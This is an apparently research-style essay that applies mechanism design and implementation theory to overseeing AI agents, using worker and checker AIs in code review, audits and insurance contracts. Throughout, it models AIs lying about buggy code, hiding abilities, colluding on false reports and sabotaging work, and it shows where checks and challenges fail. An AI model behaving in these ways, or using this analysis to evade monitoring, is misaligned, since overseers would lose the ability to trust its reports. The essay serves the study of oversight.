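The overseer does not need multiple stages if it can accept the intended outcome occurring with a probability slightly below one. Economists call this virtual implementation, and Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima developed its main results in 1992. According to *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (2019), their finite one-stage mechanisms can virtually implement every rule when players have complete information. When information is private, the rule must be incentive-compatible and meet a further weak condition.

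These results require only that players discard dominated strategies, meaning strategies that do worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do, and then repeat this with the strategies that remain. The players do not need to coordinate on an equilibrium.

A small design for code review shows how it helps to accept an outcome close to the intended one. The worker and the checker are AIs that both know whether the code is safe or buggy, and they answer at the same time. The overseer acts on the worker's report and pays the worker 6 for "safe" or 2 for "buggy". The checker accepts or declines a bet that wins 5 if the code fails the test and loses 5 if it passes. The overseer carries out this bet only one time in a hundred. It also fines the worker 5 whenever the checker's answer contradicts the worker's report.

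The checker's answer affects its own payoff only through the bet, which is worth 3 if the code is buggy and −4 if it is safe. So the checker asks for the bet exactly when the code is buggy, whatever it expects the worker to do. Given this, a worker with buggy code gets 2 for telling the truth and 1 for lying, and a worker with safe code gets 6 for telling the truth and −3 for lying. Honesty is therefore the only outcome left, and the overseer tests just one in a hundred pieces of buggy code.

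The drawback is that the arrangement depends on a very small incentive. Because the bet so rarely takes place, the checker gains an average of only 0.03 by giving the right answer about buggy code. A tiny bribe or a slight wish to see the worker do well would outweigh that. In the three-stage game, by contrast, the checker gains 3 by challenging a lie.

### When players have private information

With complete information, the overseer can compare one player's account with another's. If each player knows something that nobody else does, honesty has to be worthwhile even though no one can contradict a lie. This requirement is incentive compatibility. For every player i, true type θᵢ and false report θ′ᵢ,

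E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ].

Here θ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types. Player i averages over them conditional on its own type, assuming the others are honest.

Suppose only the worker knows whether its code is safe, and the rule is to merge safe code, which gives the worker 6, and send back buggy code, which gives it 2. A worker with buggy code does better by claiming the code is safe, so the rule is not incentive-compatible. By the revelation principle, no mechanism can have this rule as an equilibrium outcome. The overseer has to change the rule itself, for example by making the worker's reward depend on a test.

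An incentive-compatible rule can still have bad equilibria. For full implementation, it must also satisfy Bayesian monotonicity, which is about deceptions. A deception α specifies which type each player pretends to be for each type it might really have, so the players get f(α(θ)) instead of f(θ). For every deception that changes the outcome, there must be a player i and an alternative rule y, which depends only on the other players' reports, such that

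E[uᵢ(f(θ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(y(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] for every type θᵢ,

E[uᵢ(f(α(θ)), θ′ᵢ) | θ′ᵢ] < E[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ′ᵢ) | θ′ᵢ] for some type θ′ᵢ.

Player i gains nothing from y if everyone is honest, but some type of player i gains from y under the deception. The overseer can therefore let player i propose y without giving that player a reason to disrupt honest play.

*Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2025) illustrates this with a company board and two analysts. Each analyst privately sees a signal of high or low demand, and the signals tend to agree. The board wants to exit the market if the senior analyst sees low demand, invest if both see high demand, and keep the status quo if only the senior analyst sees high demand. It pays the analysts when their reports match. As with the two AIs paid for agreeing, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is both analysts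 always reporting high demand.

Suppose, for illustration, that both analysts see high demand 40 per cent of the time, both see low demand 40 per cent of the time, and each of the two mixed cases occurs 10 per cent of the time. A compliance officer with no private information values exit at 2, the status quo at 1 and investing at 0. If the analysts are honest, the board's rule gives the officer an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. If they always report high demand, the company always invests and the officer gets 0.

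The board can let the officer propose keeping the status quo whatever the analysts report. The status quo is worth 1 to the officer, who would otherwise get 1.1 if the analysts are honest and 0 if they collude on "high". The officer would therefore make the proposal only if the analysts were colluding, so the deception is no longer an equilibrium.

According to Yan, Matthew Jackson proved in 1991 that incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are together necessary and sufficient for full implementation in economic environments with at least three players. "Economic" means that, in every state and under any rule, at least two players would like to change the outcome. The theorem relies on a demanding assumption from equilibrium theory, that players correctly anticipate one another's strategies. The officer, for example, has to know that the analysts are colluding.

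### Information about the other players

A deception in which each analyst always reports the opposite of what they saw is harder to break. With the numbers above, the board receives every pair of reports exactly as often as it would from honest analysts. The officer cares only about what the company does, so any proposal is worth the same to the officer whether the analysts are honest or lying. The same is true for a CEO who values investing at 2, the status quo at 1 and exit at 0. The analysts care only about their pay and have no useful proposal either. The rule therefore violates Bayesian monotonicity.

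Yan's solution is to give the CEO a noisy signal about what the analysts saw. Suppose the signal raises the chance that both saw high demand to 50 per cent, leaves the chance that both saw low demand at 40 per cent, and lowers the chance of each mixed case to 5 per cent. She can propose to swap the board's responses, so that the company exits after two "high" reports and invests after two "low" reports. The swap lowers her average payoff from 1.05 to 0.85 if the analysts are honest and raises it from 0.85 to 1.05 if they always lie, so she would propose it only if they were lying.

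Yan analyses each possible signal separately, which matters when only the CEO knows which one she received. Suppose her other, equally likely signal puts the chances at 30 per cent for both high, 40 per cent for both low and 15 per cent for each mixed case. She would then like the swap even if the analysts were honest. In this example, the board does not need to know her signal if she proposes a more cautious rule, which keeps the status quo when the reports match and exits when they differ. If the analysts are honest, this rule gives her 0.9 instead of 1.05 after the favourable signal, and 0.7 instead of 0.75 after the other. If they always lie, it gives her 0.9 instead of 0.85 after the favourable signal, which is enough to stop the deception from being an equilibrium.

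Yan proves that if an overseer only wants honesty to be one of the equilibria, giving players extra information can only make this harder, because honesty must then be optimal after every signal instead of on average. To remove the bad equilibria without destroying the good one, Yan gives the extra information only to players for whom honesty is optimal whatever the others do.

### What sequential play adds

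Xiong (2024) proves in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games* that letting players move in sequence does not enlarge the set of rules achievable in some perfect Bayesian equilibrium. So when information is private, stages can help only by removing unwanted equilibria. James Bergin and Arunava Sen (1998), Sandeep Baliga (1999) and Sandro Brusco studied this use of stages. Baliga's setting is an economic environment, like Moore and Repullo's main one, and Brusco works with perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

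Unlike a one-stage mechanism, a multi-stage one lets the overseer follow a challenge by giving a player a further choice, such as the bet on the test, that different types would make differently. It also lets players learn from earlier moves, so a challenge that looks unprofitable at the outset may become profitable after a suspicious report.

However, beliefs cause a difficulty that does not arise with complete information. Suppose the checker in the three-stage code-review game cannot see whether the code is safe. In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the worker reports all code as buggy. If it reported "safe", the checker would conclude that the code was probably buggy and issue a challenge. A worker with safe code would get −6 from that challenge, so it prefers to report "buggy" and get 2. Nothing in the equilibrium contradicts the checker's belief, because the worker never reports "safe".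 The checker's threat is credible because a challenge is its best response given that belief. To exclude every bad perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a designer has to deal with all the beliefs that might support one.

### Why direct reports are not enough

The revelation principle guarantees that a direct mechanism, in which players just report their types, preserves one chosen equilibrium of the original mechanism, but the direct mechanism may also have bad equilibria that the original lacked. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that only designers who judge a mechanism by its best equilibrium can always rely on the principle. The proof covers any criterion that varies continuously with the set of equilibrium payoffs and gives a value between the worst and the best of them.

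In Whitmeyer's example, each of two players has one of two equally likely types and reports one of them. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies, so mutual honesty and mutual lying are both equilibria. Whitmeyer then adds a third message, C. The payoffs below, for one player, show how this can work; the numbers involving C are illustrative.

| | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
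| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player tells the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Player lies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Player sends C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Whatever the other player does, sending the message C is better than lying, so neither player lies. When neither player lies, telling the truth is better than sending C. Adding C therefore makes mutual honesty the only equilibrium, even though neither player sends C.

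A direct mechanism cannot include such a message, because each player has only as many reports as types. The designer needs both reports for honest play to get the intended outcome for every pair of types. Whitmeyer shows that a direct mechanism that always delivers this outcome must be the original one, up to a relabelling of the reports, so it still has the bad equilibrium.

Money can remove this limitation. Whitmeyer assumes that players' types are independent, that each player's preferences depend only on its own type, and that transfers are unlimited and enter payoffs additively. Under these assumptions, for any payoff the designer can get in an equilibrium of some mechanism, a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest can give the designer a payoff arbitrarily close to it.

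With two equally likely types per player, the extra transfers amount to a game of matching pennies. One player pays the other when their reports match and receives the same sum when they differ. If the stakes are high enough, each player has to use its two reports about equally often, or the other could exploit the imbalance. Honest players do this automatically, and their transfers average out to zero. Two players who always lied would also report each type half the time. But because types are independent, a player facing a partner who always lies expects the same mix of reports as from an honest one, so it does strictly better by being honest. This result does not cover Yan's analysts, because their signals are correlated.

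A similar problem can arise when the designer gives each player only the instruction it needs. In Whitmeyer's *What it is to Obey* (2026), the designer wants each of two players to take a target action, and one player has a role that makes its target the best choice whatever the other does. If the players know their targets but not their roles, they face a coordination game on average, in which each gets 0 if both obey or both disobey, and −1 otherwise. Both disobeying is therefore an equilibrium. Telling the players their roles as well removes it, because the player with the special role obeys and the other then does best by obeying too.

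### A revelation principle for AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for a single AI that acts as well as reports. The AI first reports its type, and the mechanism recommends a plan of action. The AI then receives a private signal, such as whether a piece of code is safe, and chooses what to do. It may lie about its type, disobey the recommendation, or both, for example by pretending to be less capable and then taking a dangerous action. By the theorem, any outcome achievable in equilibrium is also achievable with a mechanism in which the AI reports honestly and obeys, and which recommends only actions that an AI of the reported type can take.

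In the proof, the new mechanism acts for the AI as the AI would have acted in the original game. Lying or disobeying in the new mechanism then corresponds to something the AI could have done in the original game but would not have gained from. This step requires that an AI able to pose as another type can also send every message that type could send. The paper assumes this because an AI can hide abilities but cannot fake ones it lacks.

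Bergemann and colleagues also characterise the behaviour that rewards can induce when they depend on the AI's report and action but not directly on the state. Suppose the worker itself decides whether to merge the code, and it values merging over sending back by an amount g(safe) or g(buggy), depending on what it sees. Let r be the extra reward for sending code back. The worker merges safe code only if g(safe) ≥ r, and sends buggy code back only if r ≥ g(buggy). A suitable r therefore exists exactly when

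g(safe) ≥ g(buggy).

If the worker were a saboteur that gained 5 from merging buggy code and 1 from merging safe code, no r would work.

With more signals, the condition generalises to cycles. Let U(a, s) be the AI's own expected payoff from action a after signal s, and let a(s) be the action the overseer wants. For every cycle of signals s₁, …, s_K, returning to s₁ at the end,

Σ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0.

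Reassigning the intended actions around such a cycle must not increase the AI's total payoff. Each action occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards cancel out of the formula.

A second cycle condition applies to the AI's report about its type. Let G(t, t′) be the value to type t of the reward schedule meant for t′, assuming that it chooses its best available action after each signal. For every cycle of types in which each can pose as the next,

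Σ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

Bergemann and colleagues call the combination nested cyclical monotonicity, because the second condition compares reward schedules that must already satisfy the first. If a strong AI can pose as a weak one but a weak AI can't pose as a strong one, the two do not form a cycle. The overseer can then deter the strong AI from posing as weak by rewarding it enough for admitting its strength, provided that rewards are unlimited. Two equally capable AIs with different aims can each pose as the other, so the condition restricts what the overseer can achieve in that case.

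These results are about partial implementation. For a single AI, this differs from full implementation only when the AI is indifferent between actions. A worker that values merging at 4 more than sending back in both states satisfies the condition with r = 4, but it is then indifferent and could equally well merge everything. If g(safe) is strictly larger than g(buggy), the overseer can choose r between them so that the worker has only one best action in each state. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a similar approach in the Russian literature on incentives, where arbitrarily small bonuses guarantee a result that would otherwise depend on a favourable choice between equally good actions.

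Small bonuses do not solve the problem when there are several AIs. Even if honesty is strictly best for each AI when the others are honest, joint lying can also be an equilibrium. Deterring such collusion is part of full implementation, which Bergemann and colleagues leave for later work.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the static framework to relationships that continue over time. The AI's type may change, and its present reports and actions can affect the permissions, rewards and monitoring it faces later. Future access to tools can therefore be an incentive for good behaviour now. Tian's dynamic revelation principle again replaces a general mechanism with one in which the AI, taking these later consequences into account, reports honestly and obeys. Like the static version, it concerns partial implementation.

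## How a little private information brings bad equilibria back

In the three-stage code-review game, the checker knows whether the code is safe. Suppose instead that it only has a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time. The worker still knows the truth, and safe and buggy code are equally common. As before, the worker gets 2 for reporting "buggy" and 6 for an unchallenged "safe". If challenged, it gets −6 when its code is safe and −10 when it is buggy. The checker gains 3 from a justified challenge and loses 3 from a false one.

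### Honest almost all the time

Complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium. If the worker always told the truth, a report of "safe" would prove that the code was safe, and a checker with a "buggy" signal would conclude that its signal was wrong. The checker would never challenge, so the worker could report buggy code as safe and collect 6 instead of 2.

There is an equilibrium in which the worker lies occasionally. Let λ be the probability that it reports buggy code as "safe", and c the probability that a checker with a "buggy" signal challenges such a report. The checker is willing to randomise only if a challenge is equally likely to be justified or false:

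0.99λ / (0.99λ + 0.01) = 1/2, so λ = 1/99.

The worker is willing to randomise only if lying about buggy code is worth the same as admitting the bug:

6 − 16 × 0.99c = 2, so c ≈ 0.25.

A checker with a "safe" signal stays silent, because the report and the signal agree. A worker with safe code faces a challenge only once in 396 reports, so it reports "safe".

The overseer loses little in this equilibrium. The worker lies about one in 99 pieces of buggy code, and three in four of those lies go unchallenged, so the overseer merges one buggy piece in 132. As the checker's error rate e falls towards zero, so does the worker's probability of lying, λ = e/(1 − e). But the checker's probability of challenging, c = 1/(4(1 − e)), approaches a quarter, whereas a checker that knew the truth would challenge every lie.

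The result also depends on how common bugs are. If one piece in five is buggy, the worker lies about 4 per cent of the buggy ones. If fewer than one in a hundred is buggy, a "buggy" signal is more likely to be wrong than right. The worker then reports every piece as safe, because even so the checker has no reason to challenge. The overseer can restore the challenges by increasing the checker's reward for justified ones.

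### All code reported as buggy

If the checker cannot see the truth at all, there is a bad equilibrium in which the worker reports all code as buggy. This equilibrium survives when the checker has an accurate signal. The checker would challenge any report of "safe", whatever its signal, so a worker with safe code settles for a payoff of 2 by reporting it as buggy.

This equilibrium requires a checker with a "safe" signal to believe that the code is probably buggy. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief, because small mistakes can produce it. Suppose a worker with buggy code reports "safe" by mistake with probability δ, and a worker with safe code does so with the much smaller probability δ². The checker's belief that the code is buggy is then

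0.01δ / (0.01δ + 0.99δ²) = 1 / (1 + 99δ),

which approaches 1 as δ goes to 0. The same construction works for any positive error rate, even one in a million. It fails only when the error rate is exactly zero, because a "safe" signal then rules out buggy code.

Economists have proposed tests to exclude implausible beliefs of this kind. Under the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987, players should not attribute an unexpected move to a type that could not possibly gain from it. Here, a worker with either kind of code would get 6 instead of 2 by reporting "safe" if the checker stayed silent. The criterion therefore rules out neither type, and the bad equilibrium passes the test.

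D1, a stricter test from the same work, is based on which type would gain under a wider range of responses. A worker gains from reporting "safe" if the chance of a challenge is below one in three when its code is safe, or below one in four when its code is buggy. The checker's signal widens this gap, because a checker that responds optimally to its beliefs is never more willing to challenge after a "safe" signal than after a "buggy" one. If it challenges only after "buggy" signals, for example, safe code faces a 1 per cent chance of a challenge and buggy code a 99 per cent chance. Every optimal response that makes lying profitable also makes the honest report profitable, but some make only the honest report profitable. D1 therefore requires the checker to attribute an unexpected "safe" report to safe code. The checker would then not challenge, and the worker would report its safe code as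 safe.

So D1 removes the bad equilibrium and, with equal prior odds, leaves only the nearly truthful one. However, this assumes that the checker interprets a surprising report by working out who had most to gain from sending it. The checker never sees a report of "safe" in the bad equilibrium, so experience gives it no reason to revise a suspicious belief.

### The general theorem

In 2012, Aghion and colleagues proved that every multi-stage mechanism for a non-monotonic rule is vulnerable to some small change in what the players know. Their setting has finitely many players and states, and each player receives a signal about the state. Under a complete-information prior, all signals are correct with probability one. The mechanism has finitely many stages and messages. Players may move simultaneously within a stage, and everyone sees all moves from earlier stages.

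Suppose that such a mechanism makes f(θ) the only subgame-perfect outcome in every state θ, and that f is not Maskin monotonic. Then, for any complete-information prior μ, there are priors ν_ε that converge to μ as ε goes to 0, and a sequential equilibrium σ_ε of the mechanism under each ν_ε, such that

g(σ_ε(s^θ)) → a ≠ f(θ) for at least one state θ.

Here s^θ means that every player receives the correct signal for θ, and g gives the resulting outcome. So even when every signal is correct, the outcome can stay away from the intended one no matter how rare errors become. The original theorem also covers rules that accept several outcomes in a state, in which case a lies outside the accepted set.

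The theorem shows that some small changes in information create a bad equilibrium, though others may be harmless and the good equilibrium may survive. The change it uses is small in a strict sense, because when the signals are correct, everyone is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on. The players' payoffs in each state stay the same. Earlier results on the fragility of equilibrium refinements allowed unlikely "crazy" types, such as players who simply enjoy telling the truth, but Aghion and colleagues get bad equilibria without them.

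The proof starts from Maskin's argument about one-stage games. Because f is not monotonic, the strategies that produce f(θ) in some state θ are still a Nash equilibrium in another state φ, where f(θ) is not intended. With complete information, this equilibrium is not subgame perfect because it depends on an empty threat. Once signals can be wrong, a player who sees an unexpected move can conclude that the other player knows something it doesn't, so carrying out the threat may be optimal.

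An arbitrarily small error can add an equilibrium that isn't there without errors, even though Kreps and Wilson had shown that limits of sequential equilibria are normally sequential equilibria. Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, a preliminary paper that led to the 2012 theorem, explain that Kreps and Wilson's result requires every combination of state and signals to have positive probability. Under complete information, wrong signals have zero probability, so the result does not apply at that limit.

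The theorem does not apply to monotonic rules. Aghion and colleagues show that these rules can be implemented robustly in one stage if money is available and enters payoffs additively. Side bets on the test make the code-review rule monotonic, so an overseer that can offer such bets may not need the extra stages.

### The buyer and the seller

Aghion and colleagues illustrate the problem with Hart and Moore's buyer-seller game. The buyer pays 14 after announcing "high" and 10 after an unchallenged "low". If the seller challenges a "low", the buyer pays a fine of 9 and either buys the good for 6 or accepts the coin toss.

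Each player now receives a high or low signal about the good's value. The table gives the probability of each pair of signals under two perturbations, which become negligible as ε goes to 0.

| Perturbation and true value | Both high | Buyer high, seller low | Buyer low, seller high | Both low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer better informed, value 14 | 1 − ε − ε² | ε | ε²/2 | ε²/2 |
| Buyer better informed, value 10 | ε²/2 | ε²/2 | ε | 1 − ε − ε² |
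| Low signals more reliable, value 14 | 1 − ε² | ε²/3 | ε²/3 | ε²/3 |
| Low signals more reliable, value 10 | ε² | ε/2 | ε/2 | 1 − ε − ε² |

When the buyer is better informed, truthful reporting fails as it did in code review. If the buyer always reported its signal truthfully, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would believe the report and not challenge it. The buyer could then announce "low" after a high signal and pay 10 for a good worth 14.

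There is also no sequence of equilibria in which the players' behaviour approaches what they would do with complete information. Suppose the seller almost always challenged a "low" after seeing a high signal. A buyer with a high signal would then get about 14 − 6 − 9 = −1 from lying and 0 from honesty. A buyer with a low signal would get about −4 from announcing "high" and 0 from announcing "low". Both would therefore always be honest, but then the seller would have no reason to challenge, which contradicts the assumption that it almost always does.

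This is what Aghion and colleagues mean by saying that the mechanism does not induce even approximately truthful revelation. Their claim covers both players' strategies, so the buyer's announcements alone can still be nearly truthful. With equal prior odds and ε at 1 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high signal announces "low" about 3 per cent of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges about four times in five. As ε shrinks, the buyer's lies disappear, but the probability that the seller challenges does not approach 1. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave room for mixed equilibria whose outcomes approach the intended ones.

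*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) presents a two-agent mechanism with an approximate guarantee of this kind. For any tolerance, if the perturbation is small enough, the mechanism still has an equilibrium whose outcome is within that tolerance of the intended one in every state. This guarantee preserves a good equilibrium but doesn't exclude the bad ones, which an overseer seeking full implementation also has to do.

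The second perturbation creates a bad equilibrium in the buyer-seller game. The buyer announces "low" whatever its signal, and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would conclude that the seller had a low signal and the good was worth 10, even if its own signal was high, because low signals are more reliable when the two disagree. Buying the good would then be worth 10 − 6 − 9 = −5 and the coin toss 5 − 9 = −4, so the buyer would choose the coin toss. The seller would get about −2 after a high signal or −4 after a low one, so it stays silent and gets 10. A buyer with a high signal therefore pays 10 for a good it believes is worth 14.

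### Players who know their own preferences

In this last equilibrium, the seller's challenge changes how much the buyer thinks it values the good. Eccles and Wegner argue in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, that people usually know their own preferences better than others do. They therefore consider only perturbations in which each player is certain of its own preferences and slightly unsure about the other's.

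In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or declines. A worker with a good outside option should get the high wage, and one with a poor option should get the low wage. This rule is not monotonic, since both kinds of worker prefer the high wage, but it is the only subgame-perfect outcome of the two-stage game. The result still holds if the worker knows their outside option and the firm has a slightly unreliable signal about it, because the worker's answer depends only on their own option and the firm saves more on wages than it loses from an occasional refusal.

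The result fails if the firm knows the worker's type, for example because it knows more about the job, and the worker has only a signal of it. In the bad equilibrium, the firm always offers the high wage. A worker offered the low wage would see the offer as evidence that their outside option was better than the job, and would decline.

Eccles and Wegner prove that a two-stage mechanism with alternating moves that implements a rule under complete information still does so when players know their own preferences and their signals about each other are accurate enough. The player who moves last chooses what it likes best, just as it would with complete information. The first mover can therefore predict the response almost perfectly, and a small chance of error does not change its best choice. The same argument works if the last mover is slightly unsure of its own preferences, as long as the first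 mover knows much less about them than the last mover does.

Three stages may be too many. Eccles and Wegner give an example of a Moore-Repullo mechanism for a firm and a worker that has a bad equilibrium even though the worker knows its own type. The three-stage code-review game also has one, in which the worker knows its own code but reports all of it as buggy. By the time the worker can make the choice that would clear it, it has already been fined because the checker suspected it.

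Eccles and Wegner's theorem still does not apply if the last stage is removed and the checker takes the bet on the test. The checker would then move last while unsure of its own preferences, because the value of the bet depends on whether the code is safe. The theorem is a reason to prefer designs in which the checker moves first and the worker, which knows the code, makes the final choice. These designs suit an overseer worried about what an AI is hiding, such as deliberate sabotage or a concealed ability, but they are not suited to bugs that the worker has missed.

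### Reporting at the same time

In the noisy game, the checker runs into trouble because it hears the worker's report before it decides. It can disregard a correct signal because it trusts the report, or ignore its signal because the report makes it suspicious. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, propose two-stage "Simultaneous Report" mechanisms, which avoid this by collecting the first reports at the same time.

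A simple version for code review could work as follows.

1. The worker and the checker each report "safe" or "buggy" without seeing the other's report.
2. If the reports agree, the overseer acts on them. The worker gets 6 for "safe" or 2 for "buggy", and the checker gets 0.
3. If they disagree, the worker pays the fine of 10 and is offered the same bet on a test run. The overseer treats the code as safe if the worker accepts the bet and as buggy if it declines. The checker gains 3 if the worker's choice supports the checker's report and loses 3 if it does not.

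After a disagreement, the worker accepts the bet if the code is safe and declines it if the code is buggy, whatever it reported before. This gives the checker the following payoffs.

| | Worker reports "safe" | Worker reports "buggy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code is buggy, checker reports "buggy" | 3 | 0 |
| Code is buggy, checker reports "safe" | 0 | −3 |
| Code is safe, checker reports "buggy" | −3 | 0 |
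| Code is safe, checker reports "safe" | 0 | 3 |

Whatever the worker reports, the checker gets 3 more if its report is right than if it is wrong, so it doesn't need to guess what the worker will do. When its signal is right 99 per cent of the time, reporting the signal honestly gains it an average of 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 3 = 2.94 over misreporting it.

Since the checker is honest, a worker with buggy code gets 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88 for admitting it and 0.01 × 6 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.84 for lying. A worker with safe code gets 5.88 for reporting it truthfully and −5.92 for calling it buggy. So the worker always tells the truth, and both bad features of the three-stage game disappear. Reporting all code as buggy no longer works, because the checker would contradict most of the false reports.

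The checker's incentive is also much stronger than the 0.03 it had in the one-stage design with rare bets. But the overseer has to fine an honest worker whenever the checker's signal is wrong, which happens for one piece of code in a hundred. The worker accepts the bet in half of these disputes, so the overseer tests one piece in 200. The design also assumes that the AIs can't see or influence each other's reports, and that bugs are common enough for the checker to take a "buggy" signal seriously.

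Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms can fully implement any social choice function under complete information and are robust to small amounts of incomplete information. Their proof uses a weak assumption about reasoning called initial rationalizability. At the start, each player chooses a strategy that is optimal given some belief about the others, assumes that the others do the same, and so on. If something unexpected happens later, players may revise their beliefs in any way, so the proof doesn't depend on excluding suspicious beliefs with tests like D1.

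Sun's *Three Essays on Implementation Theory* (2015) presents an earlier version of this approach. Its two-stage mechanism extends to nearby environments with private values, where each player's preferences depend only on its own information. Sun also shows that the payments that deter misreporting can be made arbitrarily small, and that with more than two players the mechanism can balance its budget.

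These results do not contradict the 2012 theorem because they are restricted to private values. The theorem also covers simultaneous reports, so some perturbation must still create a bad equilibrium in the code-review version. But with signals this accurate, that perturbation must be one in which the worker is unsure about its own code.

Suppose the worker's signal is right only 90 per cent of the time, the checker's is still right 99 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If both were honest, a worker that reported "safe" and learned that the checker had reported "buggy" would put the chance of a bug at 92 per cent and decline the bet. The checker could exploit this by falsely reporting "buggy" after a "safe" signal. It expects the worker to report "safe" 89 per cent of the time, and the false report would then start a dispute and persuade the worker to decline. Lying would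 earn the checker 2.7 on average, compared with 0.3 for honesty. The worker's second choice is a useful check on the checker only when the worker knows more than the checker about the code.

### When the overseer does not know what the players believe

All these designs assume that the overseer knows roughly what the players believe, for example that the checker is 99 per cent confident in its signal. Robust dynamic implementation, which the economist Antonio Penta has studied, drops this assumption. It requires every perfect Bayesian equilibrium to give an intended outcome for every possible model of the players' beliefs. Müller (2020) shows that using several stages can still help. It gives a condition for multi-stage mechanisms that is weaker than the corresponding condition for one-stage mechanisms, and shows that even finite multi-stage mechanisms can sometimes implement more than one-stage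 mechanisms can.

This approach limits how much one player's preferences may depend on another's information. Suppose each of n AIs has private information θᵢ, and its preferred outcome depends on θᵢ plus γ times the sum of the others' information, with γ positive. If an AI expects each of the others to overstate its information by d, it will understate its own by γ(n − 1)d to compensate. When γ(n − 1) is less than 1, the largest misreport that any AI could justify shrinks with each round of this reasoning, until only truthful reports remain. With two AIs, this means each must care more about its own information than about the other's, and with eleven, γ must be below 0.1. When the relationship continues over time, the limit is tighter the more strongly one period affects another.

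This condition may suit AIs that work on mostly separate tasks and know best what their own tasks require. It fits poorly when two AIs judge the same piece of code, because the worker's information matters to the checker at least as much as the checker's own.

An overseer has a harder problem if it also cannot rule out any aim that the AIs might have. One way to model this is to assume that, for every strategy, some possible set of preferences makes it strictly the best choice whatever the others do. In code review, these possible preferences would include those of a checker that simply likes to challenge. According to *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021), Penta and Chen showed in 2012 that this assumption limits what can be robustly predicted in multi-stage games. No concept that makes narrower predictions than interim rationalizability, a weak requirement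 on players' initial reasoning, is then robust to small changes in their initial beliefs. The 2021 paper criticises the assumption because it erases the differences between several theories of how players reason in these games. An overseer that wants to rely on those differences therefore needs some evidence about what its AIs want, even if it cannot observe what they know.

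## Verification and penalties

In the challenge games, a lie is risky because another player knows enough to contradict it. If no other player does, the overseer has to check for lies itself. Checks cost money, so the overseer will usually run only a few and must set a heavier penalty to make up for the lies it misses.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lie is worth g more than the truth, the overseer catches it with probability q, and a caught liar loses P. The lie then gains g − qP on average, so honesty is at least as good when

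P ≥ g/q.

This rule is behind the penalty of more than 50 that random audits of one report in ten required in code review.

For a lie worth 4, the smallest sufficient penalty rises quickly as detection becomes rarer.

| Chance of catching the lie | Smallest sufficient penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0 | No finite penalty is enough |

If the penalty is exactly g/q, the AI is indifferent between lying and being honest, so lying is still one of its best responses. An overseer that wants honesty to be the only equilibrium has to set the penalty slightly higher.

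The formula seems to favour very rare checks with enormous penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies audits of people who game a scoring rule, shows that a firm that loses nothing from false accusations will lower the audit probability towards zero and raise the penalty without limit, keeping their product constant. The paper therefore caps the penalty. It also notes that people respond to the audit probability they believe they face, so an audit doesn't deter anyone who doesn't expect it.

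Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies the same ratio to a contract between an insurer and a company that runs AI agents. The company declares which model it uses. It may be tempted to declare a reliable model, which gets better terms, and run a worse one. The insurer watches how often the model fails or attempts something destructive, and fines the company if the record does not fit the declaration. Let Δ(θ, r) be the gain from declaring model r while running model θ, and let q(θ, r) be the chance of detection. The smallest fine that makes honesty optimal for every company is

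κ(r) = max over θ of Δ(θ, r)/q(θ, r),

where the maximum covers the profitable false declarations. The largest gain does not always determine the fine. If one model would gain the company 100 and the insurer would detect it half the time, a fine of 200 is enough. If another would gain it only 30 but the insurer would detect it one time in ten, the fine has to be 300.

Chen also proves that no finite fine can deter a profitable false declaration if the insurer has no chance of detecting it. The insurer then has to improve its checks, stop offering terms for the model that companies falsely declare, or accept the lie.

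An agent can also avoid a check by failing before it happens. Chen's contract puts a charge on each risky action, but the system cannot price a request it cannot read. In one set of 25 trials, about 36 per cent of the requests from the model Kimi-K2.5 were unreadable. If the contract treats these failures as harmless, an unreliable model can be cheaper to run than a reliable one. Chen's remedy is a fee for each failure. The fee has to be about 5,280 when the average charge is about 7,131, the assumed business value of an action is 1,350 and the assumed cost of a failure is 500. At these prices a company would lose money on every action a reliable model took, so the figures illustrate the direction of the incentive, not how a real company would behave.

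### Audits without a commitment

So far the overseer has fixed the chance of an audit in advance. If it instead decides case by case, it becomes a player too, and the game is called an inspection game. Suppose an audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and always detects cheating, and the overseer's payoff is 20 higher if it catches a violation than if it misses one. An AI that cheats gets 4 more than an honest AI if the overseer does not audit and 16 less if the overseer does. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

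| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| AI cheats | −16, −1 | 4, −20 |

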